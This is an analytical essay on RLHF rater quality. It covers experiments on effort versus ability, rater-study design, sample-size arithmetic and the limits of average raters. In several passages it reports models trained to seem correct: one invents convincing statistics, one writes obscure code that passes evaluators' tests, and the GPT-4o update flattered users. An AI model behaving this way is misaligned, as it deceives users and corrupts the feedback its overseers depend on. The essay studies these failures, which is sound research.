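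In one task, a model answered questions about a story and argued for its answers. The evaluators saw the question, two possible answers, the model's argument and the whole story, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. The evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

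Wen and colleagues took several precautions against low effort. For the story questions, they hired 45 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a practice round, dropping those who were very inaccurate or simply agreed with the model. For the programs, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, and kept ten, dropping those who were very careless or seemed to be copying from ChatGPT. They paid evaluators $3 for a correct judgement about a story and $1.50 for a wrong one, and between $1 and $9 for a program, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

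The researchers trained the story model in two ways, using a reward model that had learned from either people's judgements of similar arguments or votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). For programs, they based the reward on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong judgements, before training | Wrong judgements, after | Incorrect outputs approved, before | Incorrect outputs approved, after |
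|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. Random error can't produce that result, so their errors must have been systematic.

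Training had made the models' mistakes harder to spot. Before training, the story model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other. Afterward, it argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program it wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

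Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories in both cases. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

But even evaluators who used all the available time didn't have enough. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. With three minutes, an evaluator had to skim for the relevant passage and hope that the model's quotations were genuine. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The story task is therefore good evidence that hard-working people fail under bad working conditions, but weak evidence that they lack the ability to judge.

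The programming task is better evidence about ability. The evaluators could run the code, and they often missed errors because they didn't think of a test that would expose them. But there were only ten evaluators, and they used most of their ten minutes, so having an hour might have made a large difference.

### What was wrong with the training

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran Wen and colleagues' code for the story task, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question was.

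They found that the code cut off each story after about 480 tokens, so the model being trained received only the beginning. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and about 86–88% lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received none of the story. Neither the model nor its reward model could usually identify the right answer, so training could reward little besides how convincing the argument sounded.

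Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They also gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They also tried the new model with the shortened stories. Its accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. But even without that text, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems to depend on the model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

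The programming task had similar problems. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, which were one of the ways the trained model had misled people. They didn't repair this task or the story task's other reward model.

Nobody has rerun the human study with the repaired model's arguments to measure how often evaluators approve the wrong ones. That model was still wrong on 28% of the questions, and its wrong answers might be either more or less convincing than before training.

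The two accounts of how Wen and his co-authors defended the missing information both come from people who reject the defence. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team called the omission a deliberate part of the design, because human evaluation is often limited in the same way. Wen told them that the human judges in an earlier study of AI debates hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in deciding which argument was correct, while the reward models had none. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen called the setup realistic and cited two papers.

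Chandna and colleagues also say that the original paper never mentions these limits. That criticism is slightly unfair, because the original paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the story is not among them. But few readers would notice the omission or guess what it meant.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, because a competent laboratory would try not to train a model on questions it can't answer, using a reward model that can't check the answers. Wen and colleagues' own results support the critique. When they rewarded the model for being correct instead of for seeming correct, people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

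It weakens the study's findings about the evaluators less. To measure how often people approved wrong outputs, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators had access to the full story and spent about as long on it in both cases, but they approved more of the trained model's wrong answers. This happened whether the model became convincing through a realistic training process or a faulty one. But Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so we can't tell from their results how many of those wrong answers the evaluators would have caught if they had had time to read the story.

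## Which experiments can separate low ability from low effort?

Accuracy alone can't separate low ability from low effort, because many combinations of the two produce the same score. An experiment can separate them by changing one thing that might be holding raters back, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether accuracy improves. Wen and colleagues could have done this by giving some of their evaluators an hour with each story instead of three minutes.

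The table gives the result to expect from nine tests if low effort were the whole problem, and if low ability were.

| Test | Low effort predicts | Low ability predicts | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for accuracy | Accuracy rises | No change | Better pay attracts abler raters |
| More time | Accuracy rises if raters had been rushing | No change | Raters may not use the time, or may use it to learn the subject |
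| Screening by skill | High scorers do slightly better | High scorers do much better, mainly on hard items | Careless people also fail screening tests |
| Training in the subject | Little change | Accuracy rises | Training can drive away careless raters or make the others take the job more seriously |
| Repeated items | Raters often change their answers | Raters repeat the same wrong answers | Raters who don't know may guess again; a lazy shortcut can be perfectly consistent |
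| Easy gold items | Raters miss many | Raters get nearly all of them right | Raters may recognise them, or try only when an item looks easy |
| Response times | Wrong answers are quick | Wrong answers are often slow | Experts can be quick, and a tea break looks like careful thought |
| Errors by item difficulty | Raters miss easy items as well as hard ones | Errors are concentrated on hard items | Hard items discourage effort |
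| Larger crowds | The majority approaches 100% accuracy | The majority stays wrong on misleading items | Ignorant raters may guess at random, and careless ones may share a shortcut |

### When one problem looks like the other

Suppose a company advertises one rating job at $15 an hour and another at $40, and the better-paid raters turn out to be more accurate. They may be trying harder, or the higher pay may have attracted people who know more. To find out, the company should recruit everyone on the same terms and only then choose at random who can earn a bonus. It should also track who quits. If careless raters leave when they aren't offered a bonus, the group without one will look more accurate than it was when recruited.

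Easy gold items seem to offer a simpler test. If everyone who reads an item gets it right, mistakes on it must come from guessing. A rater who reads half of these items and guesses on the rest will get 75% right, so the company can infer an effort of 0.5 from a score of 75%. If the same rater gets 70% of the hard items right, the accuracy formula implies an ability of 90% on them.

The calculation assumes that raters try equally hard on both kinds of item. Imagine a rater who attends to 95% of the easy items but only half of the hard ones, because they are long and tedious, and guesses on the rest. If her ability on the hard items is 90%, she will get 97.5% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones right. The company would estimate her ability on the hard items at only 71%. It might replace her with a better mathematician when she only needed more incentive to read the hard items in full.

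Giving up can also be a sensible response to low ability. In the accuracy formula, attending to an item raises a rater's chance of being right from 50% to their ability level. If a correct answer earns a $1 bonus, attention is worth 40 cents to a rater with 90% ability but only 5 cents to one with 55% ability. If reading the item properly feels like 20 cents' worth of trouble, the first rater will read it and the second will guess. The second rater will look careless, with quick answers that change from one occasion to the next, but the cause is low ability. A bonus above $4 would reveal this, because the second rater would then find reading worthwhile, yet their accuracy would rise only from 50% to 55%.

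Ho and Suri (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, also found in randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks but not others. They concluded that bonuses work only if the task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people can do it better by working harder, and the bonus is large enough for them to notice. Workers also believed that they might not get paid for very poor work. This makes bonus experiments harder to interpret, because even the group without a bonus has some incentive to be accurate.

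Experiments that give raters extra time are also hard to interpret, because ability means accuracy with enough time, and it isn't obvious how much is enough. A rater can look up a drug's side effects in ten minutes, but she could also qualify as a pharmacist in a few years, so the definition needs a limit. A reasonable one is the most time a laboratory would pay for. GPQA comes close to testing ability in this sense, because its non-experts had ample time and a reason to try.

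Showing raters the same item twice helps separate firm mistakes from guesses. Suppose raters always give the same answer to an item when they read it properly. A rater who reads half the time and otherwise guesses between the two outputs will read an item on both occasions a quarter of the time, and will repeat their answer on about 62% of items (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5). An attentive rater with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer both times. But consistency alone can't separate low ability from low effort, because a rater who reads carefully and has no idea may guess differently each time, and one who always picks the longer output without reading will repeat every answer.

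Ghafouri and colleagues propose varying the order and wording as well. If a company swaps the two outputs the second time, it will catch a rater who always clicks on the left one, but it won't catch a rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way each time, for instance by taking "helpful" to mean "informative". They also point out that the most widely used preference datasets can't support these tests because the same person rarely judges the same output twice, though even a small set of repeated items would help.

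*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) argues that checking preference raters against their own earlier answers can work better than checking them against experts. That may be a good way to decide which raters to keep, but it doesn't explain why the others were inconsistent.

### Bonuses worth a month's income

Economists have long suspected that people would make fewer mistakes in psychology experiments if more money were at stake. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford very large bonuses.

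Each student first answered two questions with no bonus. They learned only afterward that they could earn money on the next two, which tested a different kind of mistake. A correct answer to one of these, picked at random, paid either $1.30 or $130, depending on the session. The smaller bonus was typical for an experiment, and the larger one was more than the median student earned in a month. Since students learned about the bonus after joining, it couldn't have attracted more able ones.

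One pair of questions tested whether students would check their first impression. For example, if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10, but the answer is 5.

Other questions asked students to combine probabilities. In one, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Out of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it will test positive, so a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer. People usually guess much higher. Some students got the question in percentages, and others got it as numbers of women, with a diagram.

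In the third kind of problem, students chose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. One version was about numbers and colours, and the other was about whether people in a bar were old enough to drink.

| Questions | Correct with $1.30 bonus | Extra time spent with $130 bonus | Change in correct answers | Largest gain consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First impressions | 38% | 35% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
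| Probabilities, as percentages | 11% | 47% | −2.7 points | 4 points |
| Probabilities, as numbers of people | 25% | 52% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 19% | 30% | −4.8 points | 3 points |
| Cards, drinking age | 59% | 28% | +2.8 points | 14 points |

Only the first change in accuracy is statistically significant. In another task, irrelevant numbers distorted students' estimates about as much with the larger bonus as with the smaller one. Overall, the students offered $130 spent 39% longer on each question, so the bonus made them work harder, but it didn't improve their performance much. Forty-five researchers and 23 Harvard students had predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by about 25% over the smaller one.

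Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people resist a first impression but doesn't give them a new way to think about a problem. People can easily check that a 10-shilling ball is wrong, because the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120. The LMArena voters who chose the wrong cake pan made this kind of mistake, and a bonus might have prevented it. A rater who can't follow a proof is more like the students who didn't know how to combine the probabilities.

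But the students did much better when the experimenters changed the wording. Across all bonus levels, they solved 14% of the card problems about numbers and colours and 57% of those about drinking age, although the logic was the same. A laboratory that tested only bonuses might have decided that these students couldn't solve such problems, when many could if given a version that made sense to them. A laboratory should therefore try clearer instructions as well as more money before it gives up on its raters.

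The results may not apply directly to paid raters. Even with no bonus, the students spent nearly three minutes on each bat-and-ball question, so they were probably already trying. A rater who skims each item for 20 seconds has more room to improve. The questions were also known to fool people, and most items that raters see are presumably less misleading.

### Do incentives raise intelligence test scores?

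Psychologists have had a similar argument about IQ tests. If many people don't try, a low score may reflect boredom as well as low intelligence. For years, the main evidence that motivation affects scores was *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2011), in which Angela Duckworth and colleagues combined randomised experiments on 2,008 people and estimated that rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or almost 10 IQ points.

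They retracted the paper in 2025. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) explains that their data included a 1978 study by Stephen Breuning, in which rewards such as record albums and portable radios appeared to raise scores. A federal investigation found in 1987 that Breuning had fabricated results in other work, and the journal that published the 1978 study has now retracted it.

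Removing his data reduced the estimate to 0.47 standard deviations. But the remaining studies showed strong signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to get published. After adjusting for this, Duckworth and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points, and could no longer rule out zero effect.

The psychologist Russell Warne had asked for the retraction of Breuning's study and pressed the journal to act on Duckworth's. In *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (2025), he argues that motivation hardly matters for people taking these tests. He works for a company that sells an IQ test, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but other evidence supports it. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac found in three experiments published in 2022 that payment raised scores by about 2.5 points, and that larger payments didn't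 raise them more than smaller ones.

In *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, Bates (2025) tried to measure the effect of effort itself in two online experiments, with 500 and 1,237 adults. Everyone took a three-minute test about imagining folded paper, and a randomly chosen half then learned that they could earn £2 by doing better on a second version. Before the second test, Bates asked everyone how hard they intended to try, because people asked afterwards tend to report that they tried hard if they think they did well.

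The bonus raised intended effort in both experiments. Bates estimated the effect of effort on scores roughly by dividing the bonus's effect on scores by its effect on effort. In the smaller experiment, an extra standard deviation of effort raised scores by only 0.04 standard deviations. In the larger one, the estimate was 0.27 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.62).

Bates's data don't justify his suggestion that effort may be unable to raise cognitive performance at all. The £2 bonus changed people's intentions only modestly, which makes the effect of effort hard to estimate, and 0.62 would be a large effect. The tests were also too short to give people much opportunity to use extra effort. Still, *A moderate financial incentive can increase effort* reports much the same pattern in 99 adults, who tried harder for money but didn't score significantly better.

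An experiment with schoolchildren had a different result. In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) offered incentives to students taking a test in two American high schools and four in Shanghai. The American students' scores improved substantially, but those of the Shanghai students, who do very well in international comparisons, did not. One likely reason is that the Shanghai students were already trying hard. If so, a bonus experiment measures how much effort a particular group was holding back, and the result for volunteers on a research website may not apply to contractors with a quota.

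### Ten people and a reasoning test

None of these people were judging a language model. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) did study that task in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but with only ten participants, all university graduates. They grouped the participants by their scores on a 20-question reasoning test. The participants then judged whether GPT-4 had answered 25 reasoning questions correctly, and later judged the same answers again.

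When retested, high scorers repeated 92% of their judgements and low scorers repeated 45%. High scorers disagreed with a psychology doctoral student's answer key 8% of the time, and low scorers 34%. Alsagheer and colleagues recommend that companies screen raters for reasoning ability and give more weight to the reliable ones.

That may be good advice, but the study doesn't show that the low scorers lacked ability. Someone who rushes through a reasoning test will probably get a low score and then rush through the judging as well, so low effort predicts the same results as low ability. To separate the two, Alsagheer and colleagues could have recruited a few hundred people and offered a random half of the low scorers a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus had made those people consistent, they must already have had the ability.

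The 0.45 is also surprisingly low. There were only two possible judgements, so random answers would match between rounds half the time. People who were right 66% of the time and made independent mistakes in each round would repeat about 55% of their judgements. The low scorers apparently changed their answers more often than in either case. This could be chance. Alsagheer and colleagues don't give the size of each group, but if five people judged 25 answers each, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. They also describe the high scorers at one point as legal experts and the low scorers as members of the general population, so the groups may have differed in more than their reasoning scores.

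### A study that could settle it

A better study would vary the bonus, the time limit and the raters' expertise independently, because testing them one at a time could miss effects that depend on two of them. A rater with 30 seconds per item can't do much with a bonus, and a bored rater won't do much with an extra half hour, so either might seem incapable until they got both the bonus and the extra time. Two settings for each factor would give eight combinations to compare.

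Every item would be a pair of outputs with a verified answer. Researchers could verify programs by running extensive tests, and medical claims by having several specialists check the evidence separately. They should settle the answers before collecting any judgements, then recheck items where most of the experts reject the official answer, because many errors turned up in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Most of the items should come from the laboratory's ordinary work, since items chosen to be hard for people would exaggerate the importance of ability. The study couldn't cover matters of taste, which have no answer to verify.

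Researchers can randomly assign bonuses and time limits, but not expertise. They could recruit pharmacists and tax accountants and have both groups judge pharmacy and tax items. Each person would then be an expert on some items and an average rater on others, so a general difference in conscientiousness between the professions couldn't explain any advantage raters had in their own subject. GPQA used a version of this design. The study should also include the people data companies normally hire as average raters, because a tax accountant may be unusually good at checking unfamiliar work.

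Researchers could also randomly assign half of the average raters to an hour's lesson on drug interactions and the other half to an equally long lesson on something irrelevant. If the lesson on drug interactions improved ratings more, that couldn't be because training had scared off careless raters or made the work feel important.

Suppose that average raters attend to half of the items, where they are 90% accurate, and guess between two answers on the rest. If a bonus gets them to attend to 90% of the items, their overall accuracy will rise from 70% to 86%. If raters are already fully attentive and get 70% right, the bonus will leave them at 70%.

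Easy gold items would show whether the bonus had raised effort. The half-attentive raters' accuracy on these items should rise from 75% to 95%, while the fully attentive raters should be close to 100% with or without a bonus. If a group did badly on easy items and the bonus didn't change that, the bonus was probably too small to test whether low effort was the problem.

Misleading items would give an even clearer result. Suppose careful raters get only 30% of these right because most of them share a misconception. Raising attention from 0.5 to 0.9 would then reduce accuracy from 40% to 32%, because people who had been guessing would now act on the misconception. If a bonus makes raters less accurate on certain items, more careful reading would not fix their errors on those items.

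### How many judgements would it take?

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. For two groups with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of judgements needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With accuracies of 70% and 86%, this gives about 100. A smaller rise, from 70% to 78%, would need nearly 470.

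The study also has to test whether a bonus helps some raters more than others. If it raises accuracy from 70% to 86% for one kind of rater and leaves another at 70%, the researchers need about 230 judgements in each of four groups to detect that contrast, because they have to compare two differences. Making the comparison separately under each time limit would take eight groups of 230, or 1,840 judgements.

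These figures assume that the judgements are independent, but each rater would judge many items, and careless raters would be careless on most of them. If each rater judges 20 items, and the correlation between judgements by the same person is 0.1, the researchers need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many judgements. The total is then about 5,300, roughly a quarter of the comparisons that OpenAI collected for WebGPT. The total could rise further if several raters judge the same items. A large laboratory could easily afford this.

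Showing that effort doesn't matter would require more data. If two groups of 100 independent judgements showed no difference, the margin of error would still be about 13 percentage points either way, so the result would be only weak evidence that ability is the limit. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,800 judgements per group, before any allowance for raters who make several judgements each.

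Researchers would also have to choose between more items and more raters per item. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a study of this choice by a team from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The team simulated ratings of two models, one worse than the other, based on five real datasets about subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. They found that the usual three to five ratings per item were often too few for repeatable results, and more than ten were generally needed. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if researchers divided them well.

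Checking a model against the majority's answer worked best with many items and a few raters for each, while measuring the full range of people's opinions took fewer items and many more raters for each.

This may explain why other studies seem to give opposite advice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible for the same budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds that researchers need larger budgets once they account for the same raters judging several items. Accounting for this raised the best number of raters per item from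 9 to 20 in a dataset of toxic comments and from 40 to 100 in one about chatbot safety.

In the study of effort and ability, most judgements should go to new items, because average accuracy is the main result and the answers are already known. But a smaller set of items needs many votes each, to show whether errors are random or shared. With only three votes, an item that 70% of raters get right would look misleading 22% of the time, because most of the votes would be wrong. With 25 votes, this would happen only 2% of the time.

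No AI laboratory appears to have published a study that varied all three factors. The nearest precedent with preference data may be *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), in which Prolific workers each judged nine items, including two gold items, and earned a bonus of half their base pay if they got both gold items right. A rater who guessed would earn the bonus a quarter of the time, while improving from 70% to 86% accuracy would raise the chance from 49% to 74%. But the study was about how to design gold items and bonuses, and it doesn't show whether more time or expertise would have helped more.

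Data companies are well placed to run the full experiment. Surge AI already monitors its workers closely, so it would mainly need to add verified items and assign the bonuses and time limits at random.

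## For which judgements is an average rater still good enough?

Until someone runs that experiment, laboratories have to decide which judgements to give to average raters. A rater who knows less than a model can still judge its work if checking the work is easier than producing it, so the usefulness of average raters depends largely on how often that is true.

### Checking and producing

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Football fans can tell which team is winning, and shoppers can compare two phones without being able to build either. Companies spend far less time evaluating their employees than the employees spend working. If those evaluations were worthless, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

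His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Committees still agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, though two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. InstructGPT's raters did slightly better relative to chance. Because NeurIPS reviewers are researchers, their agreement is evidence that experts can check work faster than they can produce it, but not that an average rater could check a NeurIPS paper at all.

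Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku. A hard puzzle can take hours to solve, but almost anyone can check a finished one by confirming that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the original numbers are still there. A rater who does this can be certain that the solution is right, however clever the solver was.

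Wei's other example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly check whether it works. Suppose a rater compares two photo-sharing sites that a model has built. She opens an account on each, uploads a picture and comes back later. If one site has lost the picture, she will correctly prefer the other.

Now suppose both sites keep her pictures, but on one of them a stranger can open anyone's private photos by changing a number in the page's address. A rater who has never heard of this flaw has no reason to look for it, so she will choose the site that looks nicer or loads faster. If speed and looks are unrelated to security, she is as likely to pick the unsafe site as the safe one. But the unsafe site might load faster because it doesn't check who is asking for the photo. Most raters would then prefer it, and a reward model trained on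 their choices would learn to favour unsafe sites.

### Flaws that nobody thinks to look for

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks hidden flaws like this are normal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he disagrees with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, about how easy it is to check work. Wentworth believes that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or flip-flops, he would find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that don't affect what people buy.

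To judge an output, a rater needs to know which questions to ask about it and have some way to answer them. Being as intelligent as the producer isn't enough. Wentworth may be at least as intelligent as the people who designed his refrigerator, but he can't judge it well because he doesn't know what to look for. The Sudoku shows that matching the producer's intelligence isn't always necessary either.

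Sometimes a rater knows the right question but can't answer it. Wentworth's example is a paper claiming that a certain protein controls inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or badly faked data, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is true. A biologist would do better than an average rater because she knows what other experiments have found. Even she might have to repeat the experiment, and then checking the result would take about as much work as producing it.

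Hidden flaws are also hard to correct by trial and error. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth points out that clients who don't realise a job went badly don't know there is anything to fix. The rater who liked the unsafe website wouldn't ask for a safer one next time.

Wentworth may be too pessimistic about how common such flaws are. One commenter on his post about household goods said that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features they hadn't appreciated. Buyers also don't need the best possible refrigerator, only one that is worth the money. A rater's job is even easier, because she only has to pick the better of two outputs. If both have the same hidden flaw, it doesn't affect which one she should choose, but it also won't get fixed, because her choices don't discourage it.

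Leike accepts that checking is sometimes harder. He mentions nutritional supplements, which are often bad and which buyers can't evaluate without laboratory equipment. He also warns that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to check than ordinary ones. If a program would be dangerous to run, for example, rewriting it might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggested that RLHF may make ordinary outputs more like these deceptive ones.

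Leike didn't expect unaided raters to be enough forever. In a talk called *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he said that companies could pay a lot of people for answers while the tasks weren't too hard, but that this would eventually stop working. In January 2026, when he was at Anthropic, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that people could still read and understand models' outputs, but that his team had made little progress on supervising "hard fuzzy tasks" despite spending much of 2025 on them. Average raters are in a worse position than his colleagues, who were mostly reading outputs in their own field.

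### Whose judgement is it?

Unlike the examples so far, many of the judgements that laboratories collect have no right answer, so it is less obvious what makes someone a good rater. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that raters can have three roles, which call for different people.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers don't have time to consider. InstructGPT's raters mostly had this role, since OpenAI said it was training the model towards its researchers' preferences. If a rater and a designer disagree about whether a reply is too chatty, the designer is right by definition. An average rater can fill this role well with clear instructions and some examples. But if the designers want a correct answer, the rater also needs to know enough to recognise one.

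Raters can also supply evidence about something the designers don't know. Expertise matters most for facts, such as whether a dose of medicine is right, and Coyne says that the choice of raters for these should depend on what they know. Other questions are about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a song lyric offensive. A doctorate in linguistics doesn't qualify someone to speak for the community, so a laboratory needs either a representative group or people who are good at predicting the community's views.

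The remaining role is authority, in which raters decide what the model should do. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but whether the model should refuse depends on how a widely used product should treat a political dispute. Coyne thinks the public should have a say in such decisions. On this view, ordinary people are the right judges because the decision affects them, and a panel of political scientists would be a poor substitute.

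But according to Coyne, no single rater has the authority to decide such things for everyone else. A group can have that authority if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to follow its decisions. Few rating teams meet either condition. InstructGPT's forty contractors, for example, were not a cross-section of the public.

The role also affects how a company should check its raters. Gold items make sense when there is a right answer, or when raters are supposed to copy the designers. If the aim is to learn what the public thinks, disagreement is part of the answer, so removing people who disagree with the majority makes the result less accurate. The company may think it is removing careless raters when it is removing a minority's views.

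Coyne also suggests that unclear roles could partly explain why raters agree so little. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater might take "harmless" to mean what OpenAI would consider harmless, another what most people would, and a third what she herself considers harmless. All three could be careful and capable and still disagree. This is plausible, but Coyne doesn't test it. One test would be to give raters the same items with instructions that specify whose standard to use, and measure how much their agreement improves.

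A single choice between two outputs often mixes these roles. Suppose output A gives the right dose of a medicine in a cold tone, and output B gives the wrong dose kindly. A rater who doesn't know the right dose will probably pick B, and the data used to train the reward model won't show that she chose it for its tone. Coyne recommends collecting judgements of different qualities separately, with different raters and instructions for each. The laboratory would still need to decide how much weight to give a kind tone relative to a correct dose, and Coyne leaves open who should decide.

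### Long answers on LMArena

Visitors to LMArena write their own prompts and vote on every kind of answer without knowing which models wrote them. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, compares this to a blind taste test and points out that the votes provide a signal in areas like creative writing, where older tests with fixed answers failed. For example, someone who asks for a birthday poem for her sister is a better judge of the result than a professor of poetry.

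The same voters are less reliable when they judge things they can't easily check. Findeis lists biases towards length, position and style in this kind of benchmark, and says that judgements are poor on some difficult tasks, including those that need long factual, mathematical or programming answers. A voter may like a long answer with headings and bold type because it is easier to use, but she may also take its length as a sign that it is correct.

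LMArena offers a ranking that adjusts for style. The idea is to add the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the log-odds of A winning become

(r_A − r_B) + λ(L_A − L_B)

Here L is the length of each answer and λ is how strongly length attracts votes. Similar terms can account for headings, lists and bold type. Suppose A is slightly better, with a reward 0.2 higher, but B's extra length adds 0.3 in its favour. B will then win about 52% of the votes, and A will rank first only if the ranking includes the length term.

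The adjustment can also overcorrect, because some long answers win by including a step that the short one left out, and the formula can't distinguish that step from padding. To measure how much of the preference for length is a mistake, researchers need pairs that differ only in length or formatting, or pairs in which the shorter answer is known to be right.

This bias is a reason to limit what LMArena's votes are used for. The votes are decent evidence of what its visitors enjoy reading, but much weaker evidence of which answer is true. The visitors are also not a representative sample of the public.

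### The GPT-4o update

Even people's judgements of what they like can mislead a laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

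Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction. None of the tests it used to decide on releases was specifically for sycophancy.

ChatGPT's users aren't paid raters, but the episode is relevant to average raters because recognising flattery takes no special knowledge. If OpenAI had shown ordinary people two replies and asked which one flattered the user more, they could probably have picked it out. A thumbs-up only records that the user liked the reply. Someone who has just been told that their business plan is brilliant may sincerely like the reply and be worse off for believing it.

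A rating of a single reply also misses what happens over many conversations. One compliment is pleasant, but a model that praises everything soon becomes tiresome, and its praise stops meaning anything. Once the update was public, many ordinary users noticed this and complained. So average people could judge the model's tone, but their ratings of individual replies didn't capture that judgement.

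OpenAI wrote this explanation after the event and didn't say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward rather than the other changes. But the explanation fits the mathematical argument by Shapira and colleagues that training amplifies even a modest preference for agreement.

### Does being persuaded mean being fooled?

If models are better than people at changing minds, raters might be unable to judge them independently. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive models are. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

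| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies, had been paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

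But the experts who lost were experts in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in people's views on policy questions, which mostly have no verified right answer. Someone who becomes more sympathetic to a policy after hearing several good reasons for it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The study didn't test whether expert or average raters can tell a good answer from a bad one.

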